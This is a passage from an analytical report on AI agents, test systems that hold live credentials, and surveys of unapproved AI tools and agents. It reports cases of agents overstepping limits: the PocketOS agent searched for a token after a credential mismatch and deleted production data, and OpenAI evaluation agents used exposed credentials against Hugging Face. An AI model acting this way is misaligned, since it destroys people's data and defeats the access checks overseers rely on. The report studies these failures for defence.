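Replit responded by separating the databases. Replit's *Development and production* describes an arrangement in which the agent's sessions connect to a development database and the published app connects to its own. Moving older apps took much longer. Some published apps were still using a development database that originally belonged to another app, because a copied project could keep its source's connection. Replit's *Shared database migration* gives 8 June 2026 as the shutdown date for these shared databases, more than ten months after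 Masad announced the separation.

Some Replit customers wanted their development and live apps to share a database again. In a discussion on the company's user forum, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user accepted the reasons for having two databases but found it "a little annoying" during active development. Another suggested giving the live app the development database's address and password, which would undo the separation the platform sets up by default.

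### The same weaknesses before agents

Microsoft's post *Midnight Blizzard* (2024) describes how hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the company's own email. They first tried a few common passwords on many accounts, a method called password spraying. To avoid detection, they kept the number of attempts low and sent them through ordinary home internet connections. This got them into an old test account that did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

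The account belonged to a test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud service. From there the hackers took over an old test application that already had elevated access to Microsoft's main corporate environment. They then created more applications and used the old one to give the new ones access to company mailboxes.

TechTarget's news report *Microsoft* dates the hackers' first access to November 2023 and notes that they reached senior leaders' email. Microsoft detected the attack in its own log data on 12 January 2024, at least six weeks later. So a record existed while the hackers were still reading mail.

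Microsoft says that if the same team set up the test tenant today, company policy would require the second proof of identity. That suggests the policy applied to new tenants but had not been applied to the old one. The requirement would have made it harder to get into the tenant, but it would not have removed the test application's access. To address that access, Microsoft advises customers to check the privileges of every account and application, especially those no longer in use.

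Microsoft does not explain why a test application had such access. Astrix Security's *OAuth attack against Microsoft by Midnight Blizzard* suggests a plausible explanation, that a developer may have built the application in the test tenant, connected it to the live one, and forgotten to delete the test version.

In 2021, an intruder got into T-Mobile's systems through a laboratory network. *In the Matter of T-Mobile US, Inc* (2024), which records the company's settlement with the US communications regulator, the FCC, describes the route. The intruder reached a lab environment by impersonating a legitimate connection to a piece of telecommunications equipment, then guessed the passwords of several servers and moved into a second lab. From there, the intruder scanned the network, guessed more passwords and reached other environments that held backup files of databases.

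The intruder took names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and driver's license numbers belonging to 7.8 million current customers and about 40 million former and prospective ones. For a class action settlement, T-Mobile put the total affected at 76.6 million people. *The Cyberattack Against T-Mobile and Our Customers*, by Mike Sievert (2021), the company's chief executive at the time, describes the same route more briefly, from testing environments to servers with customer data.

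The settlement also covers three later incidents, and T-Mobile did not admit breaking any rule. But the settlement's terms address the weaknesses in the 2021 case. T-Mobile must take reasonable steps to separate production from other environments, and it may not permanently keep certain customer account data outside production. If it uses such data in a test environment for an extended period, it must add protection, such as closer monitoring or tighter access, where circumstances allow. The FCC did not prohibit testing with real data, presumably because some tests need it.

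Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of old code on its live servers, with no intruder involved. The failure was not in a test environment, but it shows what can happen when software keeps live access after its purpose has ended. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

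Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on the servers that sent orders to the market. The function divided a customer's order into smaller ones, and a counter stopped it once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test Power Peg again.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg, reusing the setting that had once switched the old function on. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, customers' orders switched on Power Peg on that server, and without the counter it kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

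Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. When staff tried to fix the problem during trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on Power Peg there too. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

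An earlier mistake at Knight did begin in a test. In October 2011 the firm ran a weekend disaster exercise with test data, and on Monday one of its trading desks kept using that data to quote live prices. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved and added a test-data check to its list for such exercises, but it did not examine whether other systems could send faulty orders. The SEC criticized the response as too narrow. Ten months after the exercise, a different system at Knight sent millions of faulty orders.

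### What agents change

Abdelwahab argues that agents' actions are less closely tied to what someone asked for than those of people or scripts. Agents work from an interpretation of the task, may not understand that staging and production have different consequences, and tend to continue after a mistake. By contrast, Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, calls such cases failures of tools, not of agents.

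Abdelwahab and Madden both have a commercial interest in the answer. Abdelwahab works for the company whose API carried out the deletion, and Madden writes for Prisma, which makes database tools. Crane blames Cursor and Railway and says little about his own company's decision to leave a token in a file and rely on a single provider for recent backups.

The older cases help to separate what is new about agents from what is not.

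| Case | Who or what acted | Did it look for access? | How long did it take? | Did it try another route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PocketOS** | The company's own agent | Yes, it found a token in an unrelated file | Nine seconds for the deletion | Yes, after a credential mismatch |
| **Replit** | The customer's own agent | No, it already had access | Seconds, by the agent's description | No sign of it |
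| **Microsoft** | Foreign intelligence hackers | Yes, they found an old test application | At least six weeks before detection | They adapted their methods to avoid detection |
| **T-Mobile** | A criminal hacker | Yes, by scanning and guessing passwords | Months of preparation | Yes, through a second lab |
| **Knight Capital** | A fixed trading program | No | About 45 minutes | No |

The agent's speed and its search for access both have precedents. Knight's program did enormous damage in less than an hour, and the firm's staff could not work out how to stop it. The hackers at Microsoft and T-Mobile also searched for access. A person or a script with PocketOS's token could have deleted the same volume, because Railway's API treated a valid request the same way whoever sent it. A tired engineer could also have made the agent's mistake about which environment the deletion would affect.

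These agents are new in combining a script's speed with a hacker's ability to look for other ways in. A script does only what it was programmed to do, so a cleanup script in staging would have stopped at the credential mismatch. A hacker looks for ways around obstacles, but first has to get inside and usually works more slowly. The PocketOS agent was already inside, with its user's permission, and went looking for a token because the mismatch blocked it. OpenAI's agents did something similar on a larger scale when they found exposed credentials for Hugging Face.

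Agents make a forgotten token more likely to be used, although it can do no more damage in one request than before. Before agents, a powerful token in an unrelated file could sit for years and do no harm unless an intruder found it or a colleague misused it. Once an agent works on the same computer, any routine error may prompt a search that could turn up the token.

The evidence for this is still thin. The evidence of a search at PocketOS comes from Crane's account, and the Replit case doesn't support the argument because that agent had live access from the start. The two cases also don't establish that agents usually respond to an error by looking for stronger credentials. People don't publicly complain when an agent runs into a mismatch and asks for help, so these cases can't show how often that happens.

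The disagreement about blame matters less when an organization is deciding what to fix, because limiting what a token can do, delaying deletions and keeping backups elsewhere all protect against careless engineers as well as agents. But agents make it much less safe to assume that a live credential in a test system is harmless because nobody knows it is there.

### How often this happens

These cases show how test systems get live access, but not what share of them have it. None of the accounts gives a measured rate, and the share can't be estimated from them because companies and regulators publish accounts of serious failures, not of the many staging servers where nothing went wrong.

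The closest thing to a count of how common the problem is comes from Replit. According to SaaStr, Replit apps previously used a single database for both testing and live customer data, so the weakness came with the platform and was common among its customers at the time. This is little evidence about companies that run their own servers. Astrix Security calls the forgotten test application "not an uncommon mistake", and Madden mentions other databases that agents deleted. Both accounts come from companies that sell products in this area, and a general impression and a few examples don't establish how common the problem is.

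A useful study would take a random sample of test environments, collect the credentials in them, and use a harmless request to check whether each credential works in production. It would separately count the environments that hold real customer data, because a test system can contain a full copy of the customer database without any working keys. It would also need to look for shared databases and trust links like those at Replit and Microsoft, which a search for keys alone would miss.

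## How common are unapproved systems and agents?

Surveys and network measurements both indicate that people use a lot of unapproved technology at work, and that much of it is now AI. None of them measures what share of an organization's agents are unapproved, which is what someone planning oversight would most want to know. The published figures measure related things, and the headlines for several describe something different from what the survey asked.

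### How well managers know their own shadow IT

In the introduction to their review of 107 studies, Klotz and colleagues state that chief information officers (CIOs) vastly underestimate the extent of shadow IT, a claim they take from one earlier source. Canale and Soulis mistakenly present it as a conclusion of the review. Of the 107 studies, 63 use qualitative methods, mainly case studies and interviews, which can explain why people build unofficial systems but can't establish how many exist.

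Better evidence comes from Cisco, which makes network equipment. Its *Shadow IT and the CIO Dilemma* compares IT departments' estimates of how many cloud services their companies used with data from large customers' networks between January 2013 and July 2015. The departments estimated 51 services on average, but the networks showed 730. By the end of 2015, the estimate had risen to 91 and the measured number to 1,220, according to Cisco's *Shadow IT Rampant Pervasive and Explosive*.

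Based on Cisco's averages, measured use was about 14 times managers' estimates in the first comparison and about 13 times in the second. The average gap therefore did not grow, although Cisco's figures of "up to 15 times" and then "up to 25 times" suggest that managers were rapidly losing track. TechCentral.ie's *CIOs vastly underestimate extent of shadow IT* (2015) reported 15 to 22 times the number of authorized services, which is a different comparison because a manager may know about a service that nobody authorized.

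Some analysts doubted Cisco's numbers. Constellation Research's *Cisco Targets Shadow IT with Cloud Consumption As a Service* noted that the Wall Street Journal had quoted several skeptics, and that Cisco was selling a service to find unapproved use. Andras Cser of the research firm Forrester estimated shadow IT at 30% to 40%, according to CIO Dive. If he meant the share of a company's technology, official systems would make up at least 60% of it, whereas IT departments knew about only 7% of the services in Cisco's data.

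Part of the difference probably arises because the count gives a file converter that one person opened once the same weight as the system that holds the customer records. Companies that sign up for a discovery service may also have more unknown services than most. But even if nine out of ten of the 730 services were trivial, the remaining 73 would still be more than the 51 that IT departments expected.

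Percentages of employees are even harder to compare. Klotz and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of employees used software that their IT organization had not approved. *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace*, a review of 67 studies, puts shadow IT adoption at 30% to 40% before the pandemic and 41% in 2022, with a projected 75% by 2027. Canale and Soulis attribute the 41% and 75% figures to a prediction by the analyst firm Gartner about employees who "acquire, modify or create technology outside IT's visibility". The surveys measured different things, so together these figures don't show how shadow IT use has changed over time.

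### What employees report about AI

Employees know best whether they use AI without permission, though some will not admit it. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 58% of employees regularly used AI tools for work. In the same study, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organization's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. Free public tools were more common (70%) than employer-provided tools (42%).

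The 44% measures policy violations, which are not the same as use of unapproved tools. An employee may break a policy with an approved tool, for example by pasting a confidential contract into the company's own chatbot, and an employee at a company without a policy can use any tool without breaking one. The 61% doesn't measure unapproved use either, because people may conceal their use of an approved tool so that their manager does not think less of their work. It is also unclear whom the percentages describe. More people had concealed their use of AI than used it regularly, so the 61% either includes occasional users or leaves out everyone who does not use AI. If it leaves out non-users, the share of all employees who concealed their use would be smaller.

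The same problem affects a popular figure from a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn study of 31,000 people, which Canale and Soulis also cite. The study found that 78% of AI users brought their own AI tools to work. Since 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI, about 58% of knowledge workers brought their own tools, and some of their employers may have allowed it.

Okta, a company that sells identity management software, published its survey questions, so its results are easier to judge than most. For Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, the research firm Apprize360 surveyed 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers in March 2026. It asked the workers whether they had ever used an AI tool at work "WITHOUT explicit approval from your IT or security team". 52% had, and 24% did so regularly. Every worker in the sample had worked with AI in the previous three months, so these are shares of AI users,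 not of all knowledge workers. "Explicit approval" is also a strict test, because a worker whose whole office uses a chatbot with the IT department's tacit consent should still answer yes.

The share ranged from 67% in the United States to 31% in France. If the workers were spread across countries like the whole sample, only about 50 were French, so the French figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The gap between the two countries is probably real, but the survey is too imprecise to rank countries with similar shares.

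Among the executives, 90% were confident in their organization's visibility into AI tools. The workers' answers don't support Okta's conclusion that this confidence is misplaced, because the workers answered a question about approval, not visibility, and a company can see a tool on its network that it never approved. Apprize360 also recruited the two groups separately, so the survey does not compare executives' beliefs with the behavior of their own staff. Cisco's older comparison was stronger in this respect because it used measured traffic from its customers' networks.

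In the previous six months, 16% of all the workers, and more than 20% of those who used unapproved tools, had given login credentials or passwords to an AI tool or agent. The survey did not cover which tools received them or what they gave access to, so some may have gone to approved tools or been for unimportant accounts. Even so, this result is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring weak visibility and live access together.

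Only 6% of the workers who used unapproved tools said they had not known they needed approval, while 80% found their own accounts easier to use and 57% found the approval process too slow or difficult. Publicizing the rules would probably change little for this group, but it might make a difference in schools and universities, where most educators knew of no policy.

Canale and Soulis report that in IBM's 2025 breach study, one in five of the breached organizations reported a breach involving unapproved AI, and only 37% had policies to manage AI or detect unapproved use. Every organization in the study had suffered a breach, so the one-in-five figure is not a rate for organizations in general. Canale and Soulis specify breached organizations in their introduction but later give the figure as one in five organizations.

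Organizations with high levels of unapproved AI paid an average of $670,000 more per breach. They may have been larger, or more careless about security in other ways, so unapproved AI may not account for the whole difference.

### What security and technology chiefs report about agents

In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 82% of respondents said their organizations had discovered unknown agents in the past year, while 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents. The alliance, an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026, and its staff analyzed the answers. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

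Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes the discovery more exactly, as "at least one AI agent or workflow" that security or IT staff had not known about. Respondents could therefore count a single discovery in twelve months, even if it was a workflow rather than an agent. About half of those who found something, or 41% of all respondents, said it had happened several times. The most common places were internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and platforms for building on language models (47%).

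The alliance's survey covers agents that organizations discovered over the past year. Organizations now know about those agents, so the survey does not show that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, as the press release's headline claims (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The number of agents they have yet to find could be zero or several hundred.

The alliance also reads the 68% and the 82% as a contradiction. The two shares add up to 150%, so at least half of the respondents must have given both answers. Some of them are surely overconfident, but others may have good visibility because they search, and searching leads to discoveries. An organization that never searches can truthfully answer that it has discovered nothing.

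In April 2026, the same month it released the Token Security results, the alliance published a similar survey for Zenity, another company that sells security for agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that agents had exceeded their intended permissions in 53% of organizations, but approved agents can do that too. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), 54% of organizations reported having between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. This is closer to a count, but the range covers both companies with one such agent and companies with ninety. Some of the other 46% may have had more than 100, or not known whether they had any.

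In the Zenity survey, only 15% of organizations said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner, and the most common answer was between 26% and 50%. Many previously approved agents therefore seem to have no one who would receive an alert about them.

Nokod sells security software for applications that employees build without professional developers. In its survey of 200 chief information security officers, *The Invisible Enterprise AI Jungle* (2026), security teams could see only 44% of the apps, agents and automations that business users had built, and 80% of teams lacked full visibility. Respondents would need to know the total, including what their teams cannot see, to calculate that share, so the 44% is best read as an average of guesses.

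Nokod's figure is also a poor measure of unapproved agents. It covers tools built on platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and Power Automate, which an employer may well have bought for that purpose. Many of those tools also follow fixed steps and involve no agent. Elsewhere in the same press release, Nokod describes the 44% as a share of "AI tools" and the 80% as a lack of visibility into agents.

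Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, had the pollster Opinion Matters ask 750 senior technology staff about monitoring. According to IT Brief UK, 500 were in the US and 250 in the UK, all at organizations with more than 250 employees. Gravitee's press release (2026) reported that 47% of agents were "not actively monitored and not secured". A CSO Online story about the same survey gave 53%, and Beauceron Security's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* repeated that figure. The two numbers add up to 100, so one of them may be the share of agents that firms do monitor, but neither account explains the difference.

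Gravitee also announced that large firms in the US and UK run an estimated 3 million agents, with 1.5 million at risk of "going rogue". According to the CSO Online story reposted on longform.social, the total comes from multiplying the survey's average of 36.9 agents per firm by government estimates of 77,000 large businesses in the US and 8,250 in the UK, which gives about 3.1 million. The result depends on the 750 respondents being typical of 85,250 firms, and a few firms with thousands of agents could greatly raise the average. The 1.5 million is roughly half of the total, and "at risk" means only that the respondents' firms did not monitor or secure those agents.

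The surveys all ask about visibility, and they disagree about it most. Security Boulevard's *Purple Book Community and ArmorCode Survey Flags Shadow AI, AI-Generated Code Risks* (2026) describes a survey of more than 650 security leaders by the Purple Book Community and the vendor ArmorCode. In it, 90% said they had visibility into their AI, though 59% also confirmed or suspected unapproved AI. A few months earlier, Cycode (2025), which sells application security, reported that 81% of the more than 400 security chiefs and practitioners it surveyed lacked visibility into AI usage. Visibility can't have improved that much in a few months. The word can mean a list of approved products or a live record of every agent's actions, and a respondent could truthfully claim to have the first but not the second.

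### What machines and networks show

Software that scans computers doesn't depend on what people know or will admit. *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026), by the security company Snyk, found that 43% of the developers examined ran two or more AI coding tools and 37% ran three or more. Just over half (50.8%) had installed at least one Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a small program that connects an agent to other tools and data. One in seven developers with such a server had at least one security problem in the setup.

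These data show what is installed better than any survey does. But Snyk did not compare the installed tools with each employer's list of approved ones, so the data don't show how many were unapproved. An employer may have approved all three of a developer's coding tools, and the developer may have stopped using two of them. Snyk says that MCP servers "may be installed on developer machines outside the centralized inventory". Canale and Soulis quote the end of this sentence but write that servers "were found" there, which presents a possibility as a finding. The sample also leans toward companies already interested in the subject, because it includes early adopters of Snyk's product for securing agents.

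A second Snyk study, *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026), has a bolder headline than the first and weaker support for it. It draws on scans of about 1.39 million code repositories. For every AI model in the code, Snyk found about two other components, such as agent frameworks, MCP servers, datasets and databases. It reasoned that a security team that lists only models sees a third of the total. Snyk did not report asking teams for their inventories, so the figure describes only what is in the code, and a team that already tracks its datasets and servers would still count as blind to them.

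The scans are more useful for estimating adoption. Of 3,044 customer accounts, 1,004 (33%) showed signs of an agent framework, an MCP server or both, up from 28.4% in an earlier edition, according to Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026). The earlier edition covered just over 500 environments, so the change in sample may explain some of the increase. Neither edition would count agents that employees run without leaving a trace in a repository.

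Reco, which sells security for AI and online business software, analyzed anonymized records from its platform and found that 80% of AI tools operated without IT oversight (Muncaster, 2026, *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*). It also estimated that small and medium-sized businesses have 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees.

Both figures count tools, so the second figure, 41%, is not a share of employees. One enthusiast may use ten tools, and a hundred colleagues may share one. Reco's chief executive moved from tools to agents within a single statement to the press, but some AI tools, such as a writing assistant that only suggests better sentences, can't take actions like deleting a database. If employees try many small tools but do most of their work in a few approved ones, 80% of the tools could account for little of the activity.

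### Why the figures differ

Suppose one company has 200 agents, four of them unapproved, and its security team searches every quarter and finds one of the four. A second company has 20 agents, 15 of them unapproved, and nobody has ever searched. Only the first company would count toward the Cloud Security Alliance's 82%, although just 2% of its agents are unapproved, compared with 75% at the second. As more organizations start to search, the 82% could rise while the real number of unapproved agents falls.

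Approval also doesn't determine whether an agent is monitored. OpenAI had approved the evaluations from which agents attacked Hugging Face, but had no monitor reading the agents' reasoning. An employee's unapproved coding agent, meanwhile, may run on a laptop where security software records every command. Gravitee's figure covers agents that respondents knew about, so it is weak evidence about approval. The same is true of a survey described in Zorz (2026), *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, in which 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off but only 49% could audit every action. An organization cannot add the share of its agents that are unmonitored (as in Gravitee's figure) to the share that are invisible (as in Nokod's), because some agents belong to both groups and others to neither.

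Most of these figures come from companies that sell a remedy. Their commercial interest affects which questions they ask, though it does not make the answers false, and the alliance at least discloses who paid and who wrote the questions. A vendor of discovery software has much more reason to ask whether a customer has ever found an unknown agent than to ask how many of the unknown agents turned out to be harmless. The interest is most visible in the headlines, which are regularly more alarming than the results.

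Vendors' surveys could still understate the problem, because respondents, such as senior technology managers, can report only the agents they know about. David Shipley, who heads Beauceron Security, said he was shocked that people thought "only 53%" of agents went unmonitored, since he believed the true figure was higher. His objection is fair, although he offered no measurement and his firm sells security training.

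We can be fairly confident that unapproved use of AI is common among office workers who use AI. Probably between a third and two thirds of them do this, depending on the country and the question asked. The picture for agents is very uncertain. Most organizations that look for unknown agents or automated workflows seem to find some, but it is unknown what share of all agents these make up or how many of them hold live permissions.

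### Can unapproved tools multiply by themselves?

All of these figures are snapshots, and agents may change how fast the total grows. In ordinary shadow IT, employees adopt new tools, some old ones disappear each month, and the total eventually levels off. Agents can break this pattern if some of the programs they leave behind go on to create more. Canale and Soulis's model gives next month's number of unapproved tools as:

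Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)Xₜ + ρAₜ

Here X is the number of unapproved tools, and δ is the share that disappears each month. φ is the share of tools that are agents, each of which creates σ new tools a month. In the last term, A is the number of employees using unapproved agents, each of whom creates ρ tools a month. If σφ is smaller than δ, the total levels off. If it is larger, the total grows exponentially, even if employees add no more tools.

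Suppose an organization has 100 unapproved tools, and half of them are agents. Each agent creates one new tool every five months, which adds 10% to the total each month, and the organization retires 6% a month. If employees add none, the total grows by 4% a month, reaching about 160 after a year and doubling roughly every 18 months. If employees also add two tools a month, the total after a year is about 190.

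Doubling the retirement rate to 12% keeps the total at 100, even with the employees' two new tools a month. The model's main practical lesson is that, at any scale, finding and removing tools a little faster than they reproduce keeps their number bounded. Canale and Soulis add that this number can still be large. In one of their illustrations, a higher retirement rate stops the exponential growth but leaves ten unapproved tools per employee, ten times the level without agents.

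Nobody has measured σ, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They cite evidence that agents increasingly use tools that change things, such as a rise from 27% to 65% in the share of such tools in MCP use. That shows agents doing more, but not that their creations produce further creations. The result is also very sensitive to σ. If agents add 5% a month in the example instead of 10%, the 100 tools shrink to about 89 after a year. After three years, there are about 70 tools in the slower case and 410 in the faster one.

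The model also assumes that the rates stay fixed however large the total becomes. Canale and Soulis point out that a real organization would run into limits, including its computing budget, its employees' attention and the number of tasks worth automating. Those limits would slow the growth. But growth would be faster than in the model if a security team with fixed staff retired a fixed number of tools each month instead of a fixed share, as may happen. If the team removes six a month in the example, the total reaches about 186 after a year instead of 160, because removals don't increase as the total grows.

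Some evidence suggests that organizations are weak at deliberately retiring agents. In the Token Security survey, only 21% of organizations had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them. These figures do not give a value for δ, which depends on how many tools disappear each month, whether or not a formal process removes them.

A more basic objection is that the model treats abandoned tools the same as tools the organization has removed, and drops both from its total. That makes sense for measuring costs or clutter, but an abandoned tool with a working key is one of the main dangers of systems that run outside review. Microsoft's old test application would have left the model's total years before Russian hackers used it. An organization's total could therefore fall while its number of forgotten credentials rises. The model also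 counts a script that renames files the same as an agent that can pay invoices.

Canale and Soulis propose a field study that would supply the missing count of unapproved agents by running their detector silently on employees' computers for a few weeks. To test the growth model, researchers would also have to record whether a person or an agent created each tool, when the tool last ran, and whether its credentials still worked after its last run.

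### What each figure can support

| Figure | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| **Cisco:** IT departments estimated 51 cloud services, and networks showed 730 | Managers at large Cisco customers missed most of the services in use | How much work or data those services handled |
| **Global study, 2025:** 44% used AI against policy | Breaking AI policy is common | The share of employees using unapproved tools |
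| **Okta:** 52% used AI without explicit approval | Unapproved use is common among workers who use AI | A rate for all workers, or for agents |
| **IBM, 2025:** one in five reported a breach involving unapproved AI | Unapproved AI features in some real breaches | The risk for an organization that has had no breach |
| **Cloud Security Alliance:** 82% found an unknown agent or workflow | Discovering at least one in a year is common among respondents | The share of agents that are unknown now |
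| **Nokod:** 44% of business-built tools are visible | Security chiefs believe they miss a lot | A measured share, or a figure for agents alone |
| **Gravitee:** 47% of agents unmonitored, or 53% in press reports | Many firms know of agents they do not monitor | A count of unapproved agents, or of agents likely to do harm |
| **Reco:** 80% of AI tools lack IT oversight | Most of the distinct tools on Reco's platform escape IT governance | The share of AI activity, or of agents, without oversight |
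| **Snyk:** 50.8% of developers have an MCP server | Connections between agents and other tools are common in the developer environments scanned | Whether the employer approved them |
| **Canale and Soulis:** growth once new tools outpace retirement | Which rates an organization should measure | A forecast for any organization |

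## What do security audits find when they look?

A security auditor can scan the network, count the devices that respond, and compare the count with the organization's own list. Unlike a survey, this measures any gap directly, so the result doesn't depend on how confident managers are that they know what is on the network.

Much of the best public evidence comes from the US government. Independent officials called inspectors general audit their departments from within, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress.

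These audits can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are across organizations, because auditors don't choose their subjects at random. The inspector general's office at the Department of Veterans Affairs typically inspects facilities that the yearly security audit has not sampled or that have performed poorly before. The Commerce Department's inspector general examined how the Census Bureau responded to one particular attack. Companies mostly keep their audits private, so outsiders tend to learn what was wrong only after a serious breach, as they did with the credit reporting company Equifax. The audits are better evidence of how a gap arises and how long it can last in an organization whose own rules forbid it.

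### Devices missing from the inventory

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs deep space missions for NASA, required staff to register every device before connecting it to the network. For *Cybersecurity Management and Oversight at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory* (2019), NASA OIG auditors looked for a sample of 13 systems in the lab's register of applications that outsiders could reach, and could not find four of them.

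JPL then created a record for one of the four, corrected existing records for two, and cut off outside access to the last, which did not meet the criteria for the register. The auditors picked the 13 systems by judgment, partly from a list of critical systems, so the four-in-13 rate may not hold for the rest of the lab.

The official database had gaps because eight of the 11 administrators responsible for these systems kept their own spreadsheets and copied the information into it only from time to time. One said the database's update function sometimes failed and he later forgot to enter the device. Security staff relied on the database, so they were unaware of devices that the administrators often knew about.

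In April 2018 JPL discovered an intruder who had been moving around its network for about 10 months. The intruder got in by targeting an unauthorized Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, and from there reached two of the lab's three primary networks and took about 500 megabytes of data. The Johnson Space Center, which handles human spaceflight, disconnected from JPL's shared gateway for six months because its officials feared the intruder could reach their mission systems. In March 2019 the center was still not using all of the communications data because officials doubted it was reliable.

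More recent inspections at VA hospitals found larger gaps. In Altoona, Pennsylvania, inspectors identified about 2,500 devices on the network, but the inventory listed only about 1,450, so roughly 42% were missing. The facility had automated systems for keeping its inventory, according to VA OIG's *Inspection of Information Security* (2023). VA's technology office rejected the recommendation to correct the inventory, but the inspectors kept the recommendation because the office had offered no new evidence.

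A device missing from one inventory may be recorded in another. HIPAA Journal reported that inspectors at a VA facility in northern Arizona found almost twice as many devices as were listed in the department's official risk management system. The technology office had a separate inventory that included most of the devices, but it did not routinely copy updates to the official system. Managers were therefore using an incomplete list to decide which risks to accept. This failure is less serious than having no record at all and easier to fix, but comparing two totals doesn't show which of the two problems an organization has.

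An outside auditor's count can also be wrong. At a VA center in Alexandria, inspectors identified 3,874 devices and VA identified 4,110, according to Government Executive (2022). VA had left some parts of the network out of its count and included others that it had not reported to the inspectors. Both counts were incomplete, so the difference of 236 devices understates how much each side missed. An auditor who scans only the parts of a network that the organization reports will repeat some of its omissions.

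GAO's *Telecommunications* (2026) describes how six US agencies searched for devices from certain Chinese companies. Four reported finding none on their IT networks, the Department of Defense found three, and the Department of Energy found a small number. The report notes that a network scan can miss devices because it may not cover an agency's whole network, and that agencies can't always tell whose components are inside a device. All six agencies combined several methods, such as searching purchase records, which makes their results more credible than those of a scan alone.

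VA OIG (2026) inspected VA's healthcare system in Saginaw and again found unapproved software and parts of the network that nobody was scanning. VA fixed both problems in time for the inspectors to close the related recommendations before publishing their report in May.

Other agencies have struggled to produce an inventory at all. A 2020 law led to a requirement that federal agencies list their "Internet of Things" devices (networked equipment in places such as buildings and vehicles). Three agencies said they would miss a 30 September deadline, according to FedScoop. The Department of Education said in December 2024 that it would finish around the end of that month, but GAO recorded that it did not establish its inventory until March 2026.

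### Logs that go nowhere

Investigators need logs to find out what systems have been doing, because even a complete inventory would not show this. The White House budget office defined levels of logging and required federal agencies to reach the highest by August 2023. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) covered 23 civilian agencies and found that three had met the requirement. Three more were at the basic level, and the other 17 were at the lowest, rated "not effective" under the rule.

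This count covers nearly all the large civilian agencies, so the choice of subjects matters less than it does for the VA hospitals. The method was weaker, however, because GAO relied on documents, interviews and questionnaires, and the rule had agencies assess their own level. An agency has little reason to rate itself too harshly, so the true levels were probably no better than those reported. An agency could keep a great many logs and still get the lowest rating if it fell short of the requirements.

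The same audit found much better results for software that detects attacks on individual computers. Sixteen of the 23 agencies reported having it on at least 80% of their machines. An organization can therefore be good at detecting an attack on a laptop but struggle to work out afterwards what the attacker did.

By May 2026, nearly three years after the deadline, all 19 of GAO's recommendations on logging were still open. A recommendation stays open until the agency supplies enough evidence to close it, so some agencies may have made a lot of progress. Agencies had told GAO that they lacked staff and faced technical difficulties with logging. The budget office replaced the rule on 22 May 2026, and GAO will now look at what agencies do under the new one.

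The Census Bureau's experience in 2020 shows that logging can fail even when it appears to be switched on. Attackers targeted servers that let staff connect remotely to the bureau's production, development and laboratory networks. According to Commerce OIG's *The U.S. Census Bureau's Mishandling of a January 2020 Cybersecurity Incident* (2021), the servers' manufacturer had published the weakness and steps to mitigate it on 17 December 2019. A member of the bureau's incident team attended two meetings in early January where officials discussed the weakness, but the team did not contact the people who could fix the servers until after the attack began on 11 January.

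The bureau had a team that scanned a list of devices for known weaknesses. The remote-access servers were not on the list because the scanning team and the team running the servers had never arranged to share the passwords needed for a thorough scan. A monthly scan could have found the weakness in time.

In a separate failure, the US Census Bureau's servers were sending their logs to a system that the bureau had shut down more than 18 months earlier, Dark Reading's *US Census Bureau Failed Breach Response, Watchdog Says* reported. Anyone who checked only the servers' settings would have seen that they were sending logs, so finding the fault required checking whether the logs arrived.

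From 13 January, the bureau's firewall limited the damage by blocking the attackers' attempts to send messages out from the servers. The attackers created new user accounts but could not set up a lasting way back in. The bureau had a tool that could have turned the blocked attempts into an alert, but staff used it only to investigate incidents they already knew about. They learned that the servers were compromised on 28 January, 15 days after the first blocked attempt.

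At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the weak point was the handling of problems after someone found them. NASA's Office of Inspector General reported that administrators misunderstood their responsibility for reviewing logs. The auditors also examined eight of the lab's security plans, each covering a group of systems, and found 5,406 unresolved tickets for security weaknesses. About 86% of the tickets were rated high or critical, and more than 3,100 had been open for over 60 days.

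One of the eight plans accounted for 5,182 of those tickets, or 96%. The total alone does not show that most of the lab's backlog belonged to one group of systems. A manager who knew that could have assigned more people to those systems.

### The expired certificate at Equifax

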